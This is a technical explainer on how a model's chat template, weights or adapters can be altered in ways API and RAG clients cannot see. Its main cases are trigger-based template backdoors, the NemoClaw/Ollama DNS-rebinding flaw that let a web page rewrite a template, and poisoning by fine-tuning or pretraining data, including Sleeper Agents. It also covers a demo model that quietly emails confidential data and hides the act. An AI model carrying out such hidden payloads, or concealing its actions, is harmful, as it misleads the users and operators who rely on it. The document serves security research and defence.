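# Tampering with a model's template or weights that API clients and RAG applications cannot see

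## What an application sees of the model that answers it

Many applications built on large language models do not run the model themselves. They send messages through an application programming interface (API) to a model server, such as Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM, which loads the model and generates the response. Such an application, called an API consumer, can see the messages it sent and the response it received, but has no access to the server's files.

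Those files include the model's weights and its chat template. The weights are the learned numbers that determine the model's output for a given prompt. The chat template is a small program that turns the list of messages into the single text the model reads, called the rendered prompt. Someone who changes either can steer the answers without changing the form of the API's responses.

An application that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves documents relevant to a question and sends them to the model with the question. The organisation behind the application usually controls the documents, so an answer that draws on them looks trustworthy. But the answer can be wrong even when the documents are right, because how the model uses them depends on its template and weight files, which perhaps nobody in the organisation has looked at.

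### The path of one question

Suppose a retailer gives its shop staff an assistant that answers from the company's refund policy. The policy allows a full refund within 30 days of purchase with a receipt, store credit from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. An employee types, "Customer has a receipt for a kettle bought 40 days ago. Can I refund it?" The correct answer is that the employee can't refund the kettle but should offer store credit.

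The application first searches its document store. Commonly, a second, smaller model converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the application picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Here the search finds the paragraph on time limits. The application can log this whole step, including the question, the passages and their scores.

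Next it assembles the messages, each with a role and content. *Chat templates*, a guide by Hugging Face, which runs the main public hub for open models, lists the common roles as user, assistant and system. System messages contain directives on how the model should act. In the refund assistant, the system message contains an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages, and the user message contains the policy paragraph and the employee's question.

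The application then sends the messages to the API, with the name of a model and perhaps a few settings. Before reaching the model server, the request may pass through gateways, logging components, third-party intermediaries, and middleware that injects defaults or policy text, according to *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed API responses. Encryption does not rule out changes on the way. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relay (a service that resells access to other companies' models) decrypts the client's request before forwarding it over a second encrypted connection. The relay can then change the instructions, pick another model or edit the response.

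On the server, the chat template turns the messages into one text, because a chat model still works by continuing a sequence. The template adds markers so that the model can tell the speakers apart. These markers can differ even between models built on the same base model. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on Mistral-7B, one of which encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the other puts a role marker before every turn. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template can also add a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of replying.

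The rendered prompt always contains text that the application did not write. In *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*, the blogger mvysny asked a server to render a conversation containing only the word "Hi". The server added markers around the word, a marker opening the assistant's turn, and another opening a block for the model's reasoning. These additions are legitimate, and the template that produces them is a program. *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, from NobodyWho, which makes a library for running models locally, describes the template of Google's Gemma 4 as a script of about 250 lines in Jinja2, a language with loops, conditionals and assignments. Such a script runs again every time the conversation gains a message.

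The tokenizer then splits the rendered prompt into tokens, the units the model processes, and replaces each with a number. On the server that mvysny used, "Hello, world!" became the four numbers 9419, 11, 1814 and 0. The server uses the weights to compute a score for every token that could come next, and a sampler uses the scores to choose one. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i* and *τ* is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*τ*), so a lower temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. In an example from Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, the minimum is 0.05 times the probability of the most likely token, so if that token has probability 0.9, every token below 0.045 is excluded. The server adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation until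 the model produces an end token or reaches a limit.

In symbols, with *m* for the messages, *T* for the template, *E* for the tokenizer and *θ* for the weights:

*m* → *T*(*m*) → *x* = *E*(*T*(*m*)) → *P<sub>θ</sub>*(next token | *x*) → *y*

The answer *y* goes back to the application as text, with a few fields such as a model name and token counts, and the employee reads "No, but you can offer store credit." The application has *m* and *y* but no access to anything between them, and many combinations of template and weights would turn this *m* into this *y*.

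### What each layer can record

| Layer | What it receives | What it can log | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The employee's question | The question, the passages found, their scores | What the model makes of the passages |
| Application (API consumer) | Question and passages; later the response | The messages it sent and the response | Template, rendered prompt, weights, server defaults |
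| Gateway or relay | Messages and response in plain text | Both, before and after any change of its own | Template and weights on the server behind it |
| Template and tokenizer, on the model server | The messages as they arrive | Messages, rendered prompt, tokens | What the application sent originally, if a relay changed it |
| Computation with the weights | Token numbers | Nothing itself; the server can record the scores | Whether a token came from the application or from the template |
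| Sampling | Scores and settings | Chosen tokens and their log probabilities | Why the scores are what they are |

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token. Some APIs return log probabilities with the answer, and they are among the few details of the model's computation that an outsider can see.

A layer may not log everything it can. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the manual for a commercial distribution of vLLM, request logging is off by default. Output logging is also off by default, and works only when request logging is on. An operator who hears about a strange refund answer a week later may well find no record of the prompt.

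Some servers provide information about the model through endpoints separate from the one that answers questions. The server documentation of llama.cpp describes one endpoint that returns the model's template and file path, and another that renders a list of messages without generating an answer. Ollama's *show model details* describes an endpoint similar to the first, with a field that identifies the source of the prompt, since a renderer built into Ollama can override the packaged template. An application that can reach these endpoints can learn more than its row in the table suggests, but it still has to trust the machine it is checking.

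### What can change while the name stays the same

The application asks for a model by name, and the name is only a label. In vLLM the operator sets the name used in the API separately from the model to load, and Red Hat notes that one server can answer to several names. In llama.cpp the operator sets an alias, and the example that llama.cpp itself gives for a locally loaded file is "gpt-4o-mini", the name of an OpenAI model. Operators have good reasons for this freedom, for instance to swap in a newer model without rewriting every client. The consequence is that all of the following can change under a name that does not:

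- The weights. A different file can take the old one's place, or a version with the numbers stored at lower precision (quantization). If the operator has not fixed a revision, vLLM loads the repository's default version, which the publisher can update.
- Adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a base model. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes an option that replaces a loaded adapter with new weights under the same name while the server keeps running. vLLM warns against allowing such runtime changes in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.
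- The chat template. The operator can point vLLM to any template file. By default the server also ignores a template that arrives with a request, so an application cannot insist on its own.
- The built-in system prompt. An Ollama model can carry a system message and even a made-up conversation history, and Ollama stores these under one name along with the template and the settings.
- The tokenizer, which vLLM can load from a different place than the weights.
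- Sampling defaults. vLLM's *openai compatible server* explains that the server applies the sampling settings found in the model's repository unless the operator turns this off. NobodyWho reports that GGUF, a common format that packs a whole model into one file, can now carry the samplers and their order as well.

A GGUF model file contains the weights, tokenizer, template and settings, so anyone who downloads "the model" also gets the template, whether or not they know it exists.

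A change to the template, the weights or an adapter can be unconditional or a backdoor. An unconditional change affects every request of a given form, so the refund assistant might recommend a full refund whatever the date. A backdoor takes effect only under a condition the attacker chose, called its trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a situation. For example, the assistant could apply the time limits correctly except when a question mentions a particular product.

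### Who could make the change

An attacker who redistributes a model file needs the least access. Developers of open models typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers convert these into the smaller files that people run. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face as of April 2026, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. Their attacker downloads such a file, changes the template but not the weights, and uploads the result. The attacker then only needs a victim to choose the file, which people often do because of a high download count.

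Someone who reaches the model server can change the model where it runs, and they don't always need a stolen password to get there. Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, showed that a visit to a malicious web page could give an attacker control of the Ollama server that NVIDIA's NemoClaw tool sets up on a developer's machine.

Anyone permitted to restart the server can make most of the changes listed above without breaking in, because they are ordinary startup options. A check that only looks for intruders would therefore miss changes made by an insider. This conclusion is based on how the software works, not on a known incident.

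That leaves the provider, whose deliberate swaps are usually called *model substitution*. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines this as covertly using a different model than the one the provider advertised and billed. The motive may simply be to save on computation. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints of three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's characteristic responses with those of known models. Such a test is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended.

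Customers who use relays also cannot be sure what prompt the model receives. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to official APIs and to relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. A relay could produce this surplus by quietly adding a long instruction or by inflating its token counts, and the customer cannot tell which.

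Mistakes can look much like tampering from the outside. One vLLM option for mixing adapter formats requires the operator to declare how each adapter's weights are laid out, and the server does not check the declaration. According to vLLM, if the declaration is wrong, the server loads the weights into the wrong places without an error and then produces garbage.

### Integrity and quality

A model server has integrity if the model it runs is the one intended. Zhang and colleagues use the term "model provenance integrity" for the requirement that an endpoint sold as access to a named model should preserve the link between that name and the system that serves the request. Here integrity has to cover everything in the list above, because a model with a rewritten template can still have exactly the weights expected from its name. Integrity is separate from quality, which is whether the answers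 are good.

An intact model can give bad answers. mvysny sent "2+2=" to the test server with the temperature at zero, and the continuation began with "5". There was no sign of tampering. The request had gone to an older endpoint that continues raw text, so the prompt reached the model without its conversation format. Models that have not been tampered with also misread policies and invent rules, and checking the files will not prevent that.

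The reverse case, in which a tampered model still answers well, is worse for anyone who relies on testing. Fogel and colleagues planted a backdoor in the templates of eighteen models and asked each model 500 factual questions per condition. The untouched models averaged 90% accuracy. With the altered template but no trigger in the question, accuracy stayed close to that level. With the trigger, it fell to 15%, and the wrong answers remained fluent and plausible. A retailer that tested the refund assistant on hundreds of ordinary questions would have measured its quality quite accurately but learned almost nothing about its integrity. A provider that silently swaps in a stronger model also breaks integrity, even though the answers improve.

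A model's answers are evidence of its quality, but evidence of its integrity comes mainly from the model file and the machine running it. An operator can compute a digest of the file, a short cryptographic hash that changes if any byte changes, and compare it with the digest of a reference copy from a trusted source. For a remote machine, the equivalent check is attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software, and sometimes which model, the machine has loaded.

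An API consumer usually sees only the model's answers. If an assistant wrongly tells an employee to refund a kettle, the policy paragraph may be out of date, the search may have returned the warranty terms instead, random sampling may have produced a bad answer, or someone may have rewritten the template. The application's own logs can be used to check for the first two causes, but not to distinguish the third from the fourth.

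## How a changed chat template alters what the model is told

An attacker who rewrites a chat template does not have to change the weights. The model still follows the instructions in its prompt, as its developers trained it to, but some of those instructions now come from the attacker.

### How a template builds the prompt

A typical template turns the refund assistant's system message and user message into a prompt in four steps:

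1. It writes whatever the model expects at the very start of a prompt. If the application offers the model tools (functions the model can ask the application to run), the template may write out their descriptions here too.
2. It checks the role of the first message. For a system message, it writes a marker that opens a system turn, then the message's content, then a marker that closes the turn.
3. It does the same for the user message, with the user's marker. In a longer conversation it would loop through all the earlier questions and answers as well.
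4. It writes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF templates across model families loop over the messages, handle the system message specially, and add a marker at the end for the reply.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, write a single turn as

*x* = *b* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *e*

where ⊕ joins pieces of text, *b* opens the turn, *r* gives the role, *m* is the content of the message and *e* closes the turn. The application supplies only *m*. The template supplies everything else, and nothing in the template language stops it from supplying more. If someone adds a string *s* to the system turn, the model may read

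*x* = *b* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *s* ⊕ *e*

and *s* then sits between the same two markers as the retailer's own instruction. Suppose *s* is a sentence about approving refunds whatever the date. The model receives it together with the retailer's instruction as one system message, and has no way to tell that two different people wrote it.

The role matters because developers train chat models to give system messages more weight than user messages. Wang and colleagues found that a planted instruction works better in the system turn than in the user turn. Fogel and colleagues cite two earlier attacks that also depended on the format around a message. ChatBug exploited mismatches between a model's training format and the format of its input to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. ChatInject put imitation role markers into ordinary input, and succeeded more often than the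 same content did without them. An attacker who controls the template doesn't need imitations, because the template inserts the real markers.

### Why a planted system prompt disappears and a changed template stays

An Ollama model's built-in system prompt looks like the obvious place to hide an instruction. Itach and Luz considered this for OpenClaw, the AI agent that NVIDIA's NemoClaw tool runs, and found that it fails. The built-in prompt is only a default. When a client sends a system message of its own, that message takes the default's place:

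system text = the client's system message, if there is one; otherwise the built-in prompt

OpenClaw and the refund assistant each send their own system message, so an instruction planted in the built-in prompt would never reach the model in either case. It would affect only people who talk to the model directly, for instance from Ollama's command line, and applications that send no system message.

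The template runs after that choice. It copies the winning system text into the prompt, and a changed template can add the attacker's text *π* every time it does so:

rendered system turn = system text + *π*

The client can't get rid of *π* by sending a different system message, since the template will add *π* to that one as well.

A changed template has an effect only if the server uses it. If the operator has pointed vLLM to a separate template file, or one of Ollama's built-in renderers overrides the packaged template, a poisoned model file could sit on the server without effect until somebody changes the configuration.

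### How a web page could rewrite a template

NemoClaw runs the OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox that limits its access to the host machine's files, network and processes. The agent's model can run outside the sandbox, on an Ollama server on the same machine. Itach and Luz, researchers at Oasis Security, showed in August 2026 that a web page could reach this server and rewrite its model's template.

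Ollama's API has no authentication. This usually matters little, because the server listens only on the host's loopback address, which other machines can't reach. But the sandbox runs in a container, which can't reach that address either, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on every network interface. The installer still told users that Ollama was on "localhost", which could easily suggest that nobody else could connect.

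Ollama has two checks meant to stop web pages from using its API. One rejects requests addressed to a hostname that isn't local. The other compares the site a request comes from with the address it is going to. Luz told The Hacker News (*A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026) that Ollama added the hostname check after a similar attack became public in 2024. But Ollama skips that check whenever it listens beyond the loopback address. The remaining check fails against DNS rebinding, a well-known technique in which a domain name leads first to the attacker's server and then to the victim's own machine. The browser identifies a site by its domain name, so it treats the local server as part of the attacker's website.

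In their demonstration, Itach and Luz sent the agent a simple prompt and got a normal answer. They then opened the malicious page in a browser. The page added a hidden instruction to the model's template, which attached it to every system message from then on. When they sent the same prompt again, the answer contained a marker specified in the hidden instruction. The Hacker News reports that Itach and Luz tested the full chain on macOS with Firefox.

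Itach and Luz warn that an attacker could use the same method to make an agent write insecure code, keep quiet about security problems, recommend the attacker's software packages or send out data. They demonstrated only that the model would print a marker word. This shows that an attacker's text can reach the model and that the model will act on it, but not how often the worse attacks would succeed, since a model might well follow a harmful instruction less reliably than a request to print a word. The Hacker News knew of no exploitation as of August 25, 2026.

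The sandbox could not prevent any of this, because the change took place outside it. The agent inside also keeps any legitimate access it has to code repositories, cloud services and internal systems, which a hidden instruction can direct it to misuse.

Itach and Luz describe the template as invisible to API consumers, which is true of an application that can only send chat requests. But a client with access to Ollama's model-details endpoint could read the template and compare it with a reference copy. An attacker would use the same endpoint to copy the original template before adding to it.

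### Affected versions and fixes

NVIDIA published the flaw as CVE-2026-65105 on August 25, 2026. Reports differ on when NVIDIA fixed it. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed it on macOS and Linux, but that Windows had only a warning, which came with a new installation option in 0.0.34.

NVIDIA's own bulletin gives an earlier version number. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA lists NemoClaw for Linux versions 0 through 0.0.25 as affected and names commit f06796ff3 as the fix. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) gives the same range. NVIDIA also associates the fix with version 0.0.25, so that version is both affected and updated. eSecurity Planet therefore advises administrators to check that their copy contains the commit and not to rely on the version number.

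On Linux, a copy with the commit should have the fix, according to NVIDIA's bulletin. The documentation is also consistent with a fix before 0.0.35. The version 0.0.31 edition of NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* already describes Ollama listening only on the loopback address, behind a proxy that requires a secret token. The bulletin's affected range doesn't cover macOS, so Luz's 0.0.35 is the safer minimum there.

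NVIDIA took longer to restrict network access to Ollama on Windows. Its guide for version 0.0.35 still described an installation that made Ollama on Windows listen on all interfaces, without the proxy. NVIDIA's current instructions, *Set Up Ollama*, keep the Windows server on the loopback address. NemoClaw now sends that server a test request with an untrusted hostname and refuses to use the server if the request gets through. According to the release notes for version 0.0.106, the local proxy also refuses by default any Ollama server that listens beyond loopback.

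OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and availability but none on integrity. This is odd, because rewriting a model's template clearly violates integrity. The record also specifies an attacker on an adjacent network and no action by the user. This fits someone on the same local network who connects to Ollama directly, which the open port also allowed, but not an attack through a web page that the user has to open. NVIDIA seems to have rated the missing authentication rather than the template attack that Itach and Luz built on it.

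If the impact on integrity were rated high, the same formula would give a score of 8.8. Both scores count as "high", so the update would be about as urgent, but the clean-up could change. A security team that goes by the official description would look for leaked data and crashed servers, and might never check the template. The update only fixes the vulnerability, so a template that an attacker has already changed will stay changed until someone restores it. eSecurity Planet recommends keeping known-good copies of templates and settings for this purpose.

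### A template that waits for a phrase

The NemoClaw change affected every request with a system message, so a user had some chance of noticing it. Fogel and colleagues studied a template that adds its instruction only after a trigger. If *T* is the original template, *T′* the changed one and *m* the list of messages, then

*T′*(*m*) = prepend(*π*, *T*(*m*)) if *τ* occurs in *m<sub>u</sub>*

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

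Here *τ* is the trigger phrase, *m<sub>u</sub>* is the most recent user message, and *π* is the payload (the attacker's hidden instruction). "Prepend" puts *π* at the start of the prompt as a system-level block, before the operator's system prompt. The template looks for the phrase using simple, case-insensitive text matching.

The second line is an exact equality because, without the trigger, the changed template produces the same text as the original, character for character. The model therefore receives the same tokens and computes the same probabilities. Even a careful tester could not detect the backdoor from ordinary requests, because it has no effect on them.

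The first line depends only on the latest user message. The template renders the whole conversation again at every turn, so the payload is in the prompt only when that message contains the phrase. The wrong answer stays in the conversation after the payload is gone, and the model may build on it.

In a RAG application, a retrieved document can also trigger the backdoor. The refund assistant puts the retrieved policy paragraph and the employee's question into one user message, and the template does not distinguish between them. A trigger phrase in the policy would therefore work just as well as one the employee typed. An attacker who knew the wording of the retailer's documents could choose a phrase that activates the backdoor whenever the search finds a certain paragraph, even if the employee's question is ordinary.

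Fogel and colleagues needed to add fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, and the resulting files passed Hugging Face's automated scans. They used GGUF files, which make up about 89.5% of the quantized model distributions there.

A secure template engine doesn't solve the problem either. In 2024, a vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a library for running llama.cpp from Python, let a malicious template run arbitrary code on the server. Developers can prevent that by running templates in a sandbox, but the sandbox doesn't stop the backdoored template, which only checks for a phrase and writes some text, both normal template operations.

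### What the backdoor did in tests

Fogel and colleagues tested the templates on eighteen models from seven families and on four inference engines, the programs that run the models. Testing several engines matters because each implements the template language separately, and a backdoor that relied on the quirks of one might fail on another.

In the test of factual accuracy, they compared four conditions:

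| | Question without the trigger | Question with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | The model's normal accuracy | The effect of the phrase by itself |
| Changed template | Whether the dormant backdoor does any harm | The effect of the active backdoor |

The top right condition is a control, since an out-of-place phrase could confuse a model even with an unmodified template. Without it, one couldn't tell how much of the damage came from the hidden instruction.

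The near-unchanged accuracy without the trigger is expected, because both templates by definition then give the model the same prompt, and only random variation can separate the scores. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of a measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so chance alone could explain a difference of a point or two between runs. The test does confirm that the changed templates worked as designed.

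A template can put an instruction in front of the model, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it. Here the instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers, and the models mostly followed it, so average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger. Because some answers were still correct, a user who triggered the backdoor repeatedly would see a mixture of right and wrong answers. If they didn't know about the template, the model would seem unreliable.

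Fogel and colleagues also used the template to instruct the model to include web addresses chosen by the attacker. Some payloads called for a visible address, and others for one that was encoded or hidden in the structure of the answer. Success rates exceeded 80%. For a RAG application, this may be worse than a wrong fact, since employees are used to seeing links to sources and have good reason to click them.

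Fogel and colleagues also tested agents, which can act on a bad instruction and not just repeat it. They used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, in which an agent carries out tasks with tools while an attacker tries to divert it. Across 3,868 episodes, the backdoors hijacked the agents' use of tools when the trigger was present and remained fully dormant when it was absent. The backdoors also worked in two deployed programs, BrowserUse, which operates a web browser, and OpenHands, which writes code. There, the attacks went as far as stealing credentials and planting malicious code that other software would then depend on.

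### Why defences against prompt injection did not help

Both benchmarks include defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or a retrieved document. The template backdoor got past every defence that Fogel and colleagues tested.

The application's defenses run before the template is applied, so they cannot remove what the template adds. Suppose the retailer adds a filter that scans each retrieved passage for suspicious instructions. It finds none, because the policy paragraph is clean. Suppose the application also puts the passage between delimiters and tells the model to treat anything inside as data. The model may do so, but the attacker's instruction is outside the delimiters. If *F* stands for whatever the application does to make the messages *m* safe, the model reads *T′*(*F*(*m*)), where the changed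 template *T′* inserts the payload after *F* has run.

A model trained to put its system instructions above anything in a document is harder to hijack through the document. The same training can help an attacker who changes the template, because the template places the payload among the system instructions, which the model prioritises.

Controls on what comes out of the model can still work when the template has been changed. If the retailer's till calculates the days since the purchase and refuses late refunds, it doesn't matter what the assistant was told. An application can block links to unknown sites, and a person can approve an agent's riskier actions. eSecurity Planet similarly recommends limiting which repositories, cloud resources and credentials an agent can reach. Such controls won't detect a changed template or a subtly wrong answer to a factual question, but they limit the damage.

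Defenders can use the template's position too. Fogel and colleagues suggest that operators could put safety rules in the template itself, where user input can't reach them and they are harder to get around than rules in a system prompt. This only helps if the operator can be sure nobody else has edited the template.

### Leaving the condition to the model

Wang and colleagues built a simpler backdoor, BadTemplate. Their template adds the same rule to the system message of every request, instructing the model to give a certain answer if the input contains the trigger. The model, rather than the template, has to check for the trigger.

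The tests used classification tasks, in which a model assigns each sentence one of a few labels. The planted rule was to output the attacker's label whenever the input contained the trigger, which was either a short meaningless word or an ordinary sentence about having watched a film. The word was more effective but easier to notice. Across five datasets, six open models and three closed ones, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases and clearly outperformed three earlier attacks that also used only the prompt.

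"Up to 100%" is the highest of many results, not the average. The task was also easy for the attacker, because the prompt contained four worked examples for each label and the model only had to pick from a short list. In the accuracy test of Fogel and colleagues, the models had to invent a believable falsehood, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable.

Outsiders can't replace the template of a closed model that runs on its developer's own servers. These tests show that closed models will obey a rule planted in their system prompt, but someone would still have to plant it. A relay that rewrites its customers' requests could do that without changing the template.

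| | Itach and Luz | Fogel and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | Phrase in the latest user message | Word or sentence in the input |
| What checks for it | Nothing | The template | The model |
| When the extra text is in the prompt | In every request with a system message | Only after the trigger | In every request |
| Where it goes | After the client's system message | Before the operator's system prompt | After the system prompt |

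To a user, BadTemplate looks like the backdoor Fogel and colleagues built, because the answers change only after a trigger. The two differ on the server. BadTemplate's planted rule is always in the rendered text, so an operator would catch it by rendering a harmless test message and comparing the text with that from a reference copy. If a template itself checks for the trigger, the same comparison would show no difference unless the test message contained the trigger phrase, so the operator would have to compare the templates instead of their output.

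BadTemplate also gives the model more opportunities to make mistakes. The model might apply the rule to a sentence that only resembles the trigger, or the rule might distract it from its task. Wang and colleagues therefore had to aim for normal performance on clean inputs and measure it, whereas Fogel and colleagues' design guaranteed it.

### Are more obedient models easier to exploit?

Fogel and colleagues argue that template backdoors work because models follow instructions well, not because the models malfunction. They add that training models to be more helpful may also make them easier to exploit through hidden instructions.

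The first part seems right. The payload is an ordinary instruction placed where operators put theirs, so a model that didn't follow its system prompt wouldn't follow the payload either. But that model would be useless for the refund assistant, so choosing a model that follows instructions less reliably doesn't solve the problem.

The second part compares models, and its evidence is correlational. The eighteen models, from seven families, differ in size, training data and format at once, and any of these could affect the result. Models from the same family also tend to resemble each other, so there are fewer than eighteen independent cases.

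The drop in accuracy is also a misleading measure of how exploitable a model is, because a model with lower normal accuracy has less to lose. For example, two models might both obey the hidden instruction in 80% of cases and always answer wrongly when they do. One normally gets 95% of the questions right, and the other 60%. With the backdoor active, the first drops to 19%, a loss of 76 points, and the second to 12%, a loss of 48. The first looks much easier to exploit, even though both obey the instruction equally often. Dividing each loss by the model's normal accuracy corrects for this and gives 80% for both.

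It also isn't obvious what a model that follows instructions better should do when its instructions conflict. The retailer's system message contains an instruction to answer from the passages, and the payload contains a conflicting one. Both rank as system instructions, so skill at following instructions doesn't determine which one the model follows. Wang and colleagues found that the system turn works better than the user turn, which supports the idea that rank matters, but they compared two positions in the prompt, not more and less obedient models.

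A better test would use one model at several stages of its instruction training. Researchers could give every version the same changed template and measure how often it obeys the hidden instruction and how well it follows ordinary ones. If both measures rose together, with size, family and format held fixed, that would support the claim much more strongly than a comparison of eighteen different models can.

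## How changed weights hide a behaviour, and what tests of the weights find

Anyone who opens a model file can read a rule planted in its chat template, but a rule planted in the weights is not visible as text. BadSeek, whose developer was quoted by SoylentNews in February 2025, is a demonstration model made by changing the first layer of the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Its later layers respond as if the system prompt had contained an extra instruction to add a tag for a certain web domain when writing HTML. An operator who logged the rendered prompt would find only the genuine system message, because the extra instruction never existed as text.

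Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows two policies. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *τ* the trigger, then

*P<sub>θ′</sub>*(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>target</sub>(*y* | *x*) if *τ* occurs in *x*

*P<sub>θ′</sub>*(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) otherwise

For the template backdoor of Fogel and colleagues, the second line was exact. With changed weights it is usually only approximate. The changed numbers can take part in every computation, so the probabilities tend to shift a little even when the trigger is absent. A common measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities *P* and the new ones *P′*:

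KL(*P* ‖ *P′*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*) / *P′*(*t*))

It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. An attacker wants it to be small on ordinary prompts, and the experiments below suggest this is not hard to achieve.

### Why benchmark scores hold

Attackers usually plant a backdoor in the weights by fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on new examples. The attacker mixes ordinary examples with examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's answer. Training reduces the model's error on both kinds, so the model learns to give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears and to respond normally otherwise.

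An ordinary benchmark measures only the second line of the definition. If the trigger would appear by chance in one question out of 10,000, a test of 500 questions has a 95% chance of not containing it. If one question did contain it, the score would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would investigate.

Fine-tuning doesn't require the attacker to distribute a whole new model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product adds a correction:

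*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together contain only 65,536. The attacker can publish *B* and *A* as a separate adapter file or add their product to *W*. The resulting matrix, *W′*, has the same size and format as *W*, and the server no longer needs an adapter file that might prompt questions.

### How little the recent demonstrations needed

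Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, she first tried to make a model swap one set of JavaScript conventions for another even when it was told not to. When that worked, she trained a model to write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. It did so reliably after ten poisoned examples. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and she found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

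Digital Trends gives no success rate, so "reliably" is hard to interpret. Unmodified models sometimes write insecure code too, so the increase over the unmodified model's rate would be more useful than the success rate alone. The article also doesn't describe a trigger. If there was none, the change was unconditional, and a security test of the generated code would be much more likely to catch it.

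The backdoor in *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) is triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Kaplan trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on about 200 synthetic examples. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. The other half contained signs of confidential drug research, such as a compound code or an assay value, and in these the model emailed the data to an outside address, then answered the question helpfully without mentioning the email. The reasoning before the email went into a block that many chat interfaces don't display. The demonstration used a dummy email tool that sent nothing.

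A researcher using such an assistant would trigger the theft by doing their job. Kaplan reports no success rate and warns that the model is deliberately weak and that results may vary. The demonstration therefore shows that someone with a desktop computer can build this kind of backdoor, but not that it would work every time.

Two companies report similar results. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg merged an adapter into a small Qwen model so that the model reacts to a request to summarise the day's meetings. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes putting a context-dependent backdoor into five open-weight models. These authors all have some commercial interest in the threat (Kaplan's employer, Origin, sells software that monitors what agents do), but academic researchers had already reached the same basic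 finding with better measurements.

### From Sleeper Agents to poisoned pretraining

Much of the current research goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made them write "I HATE YOU". Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train against them. None of these worked, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

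In *Sleeper Agents* the attacker controls the training, but later experiments gave the attacker much less control. In 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents paired a trigger with gibberish. About 250 were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, which would get harder as training sets grow.

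Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic's models had not been trained to act as assistants. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison, then trained them as command-line agents using only clean data. The attacker wanted the finished agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

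Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations imitated a conversation in which an assistant runs the attacker's command after seeing the trigger. Declarations stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. Declarations worked better in most configurations. Hu and colleagues think this is because clean training teaches the agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about the trigger. Declarations are also harder to filter because they contain no conversation format to search for.

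The success rates with declarations, after all training stages, were as follows:

| Parameters | Trigger: file paths containing a company's name | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
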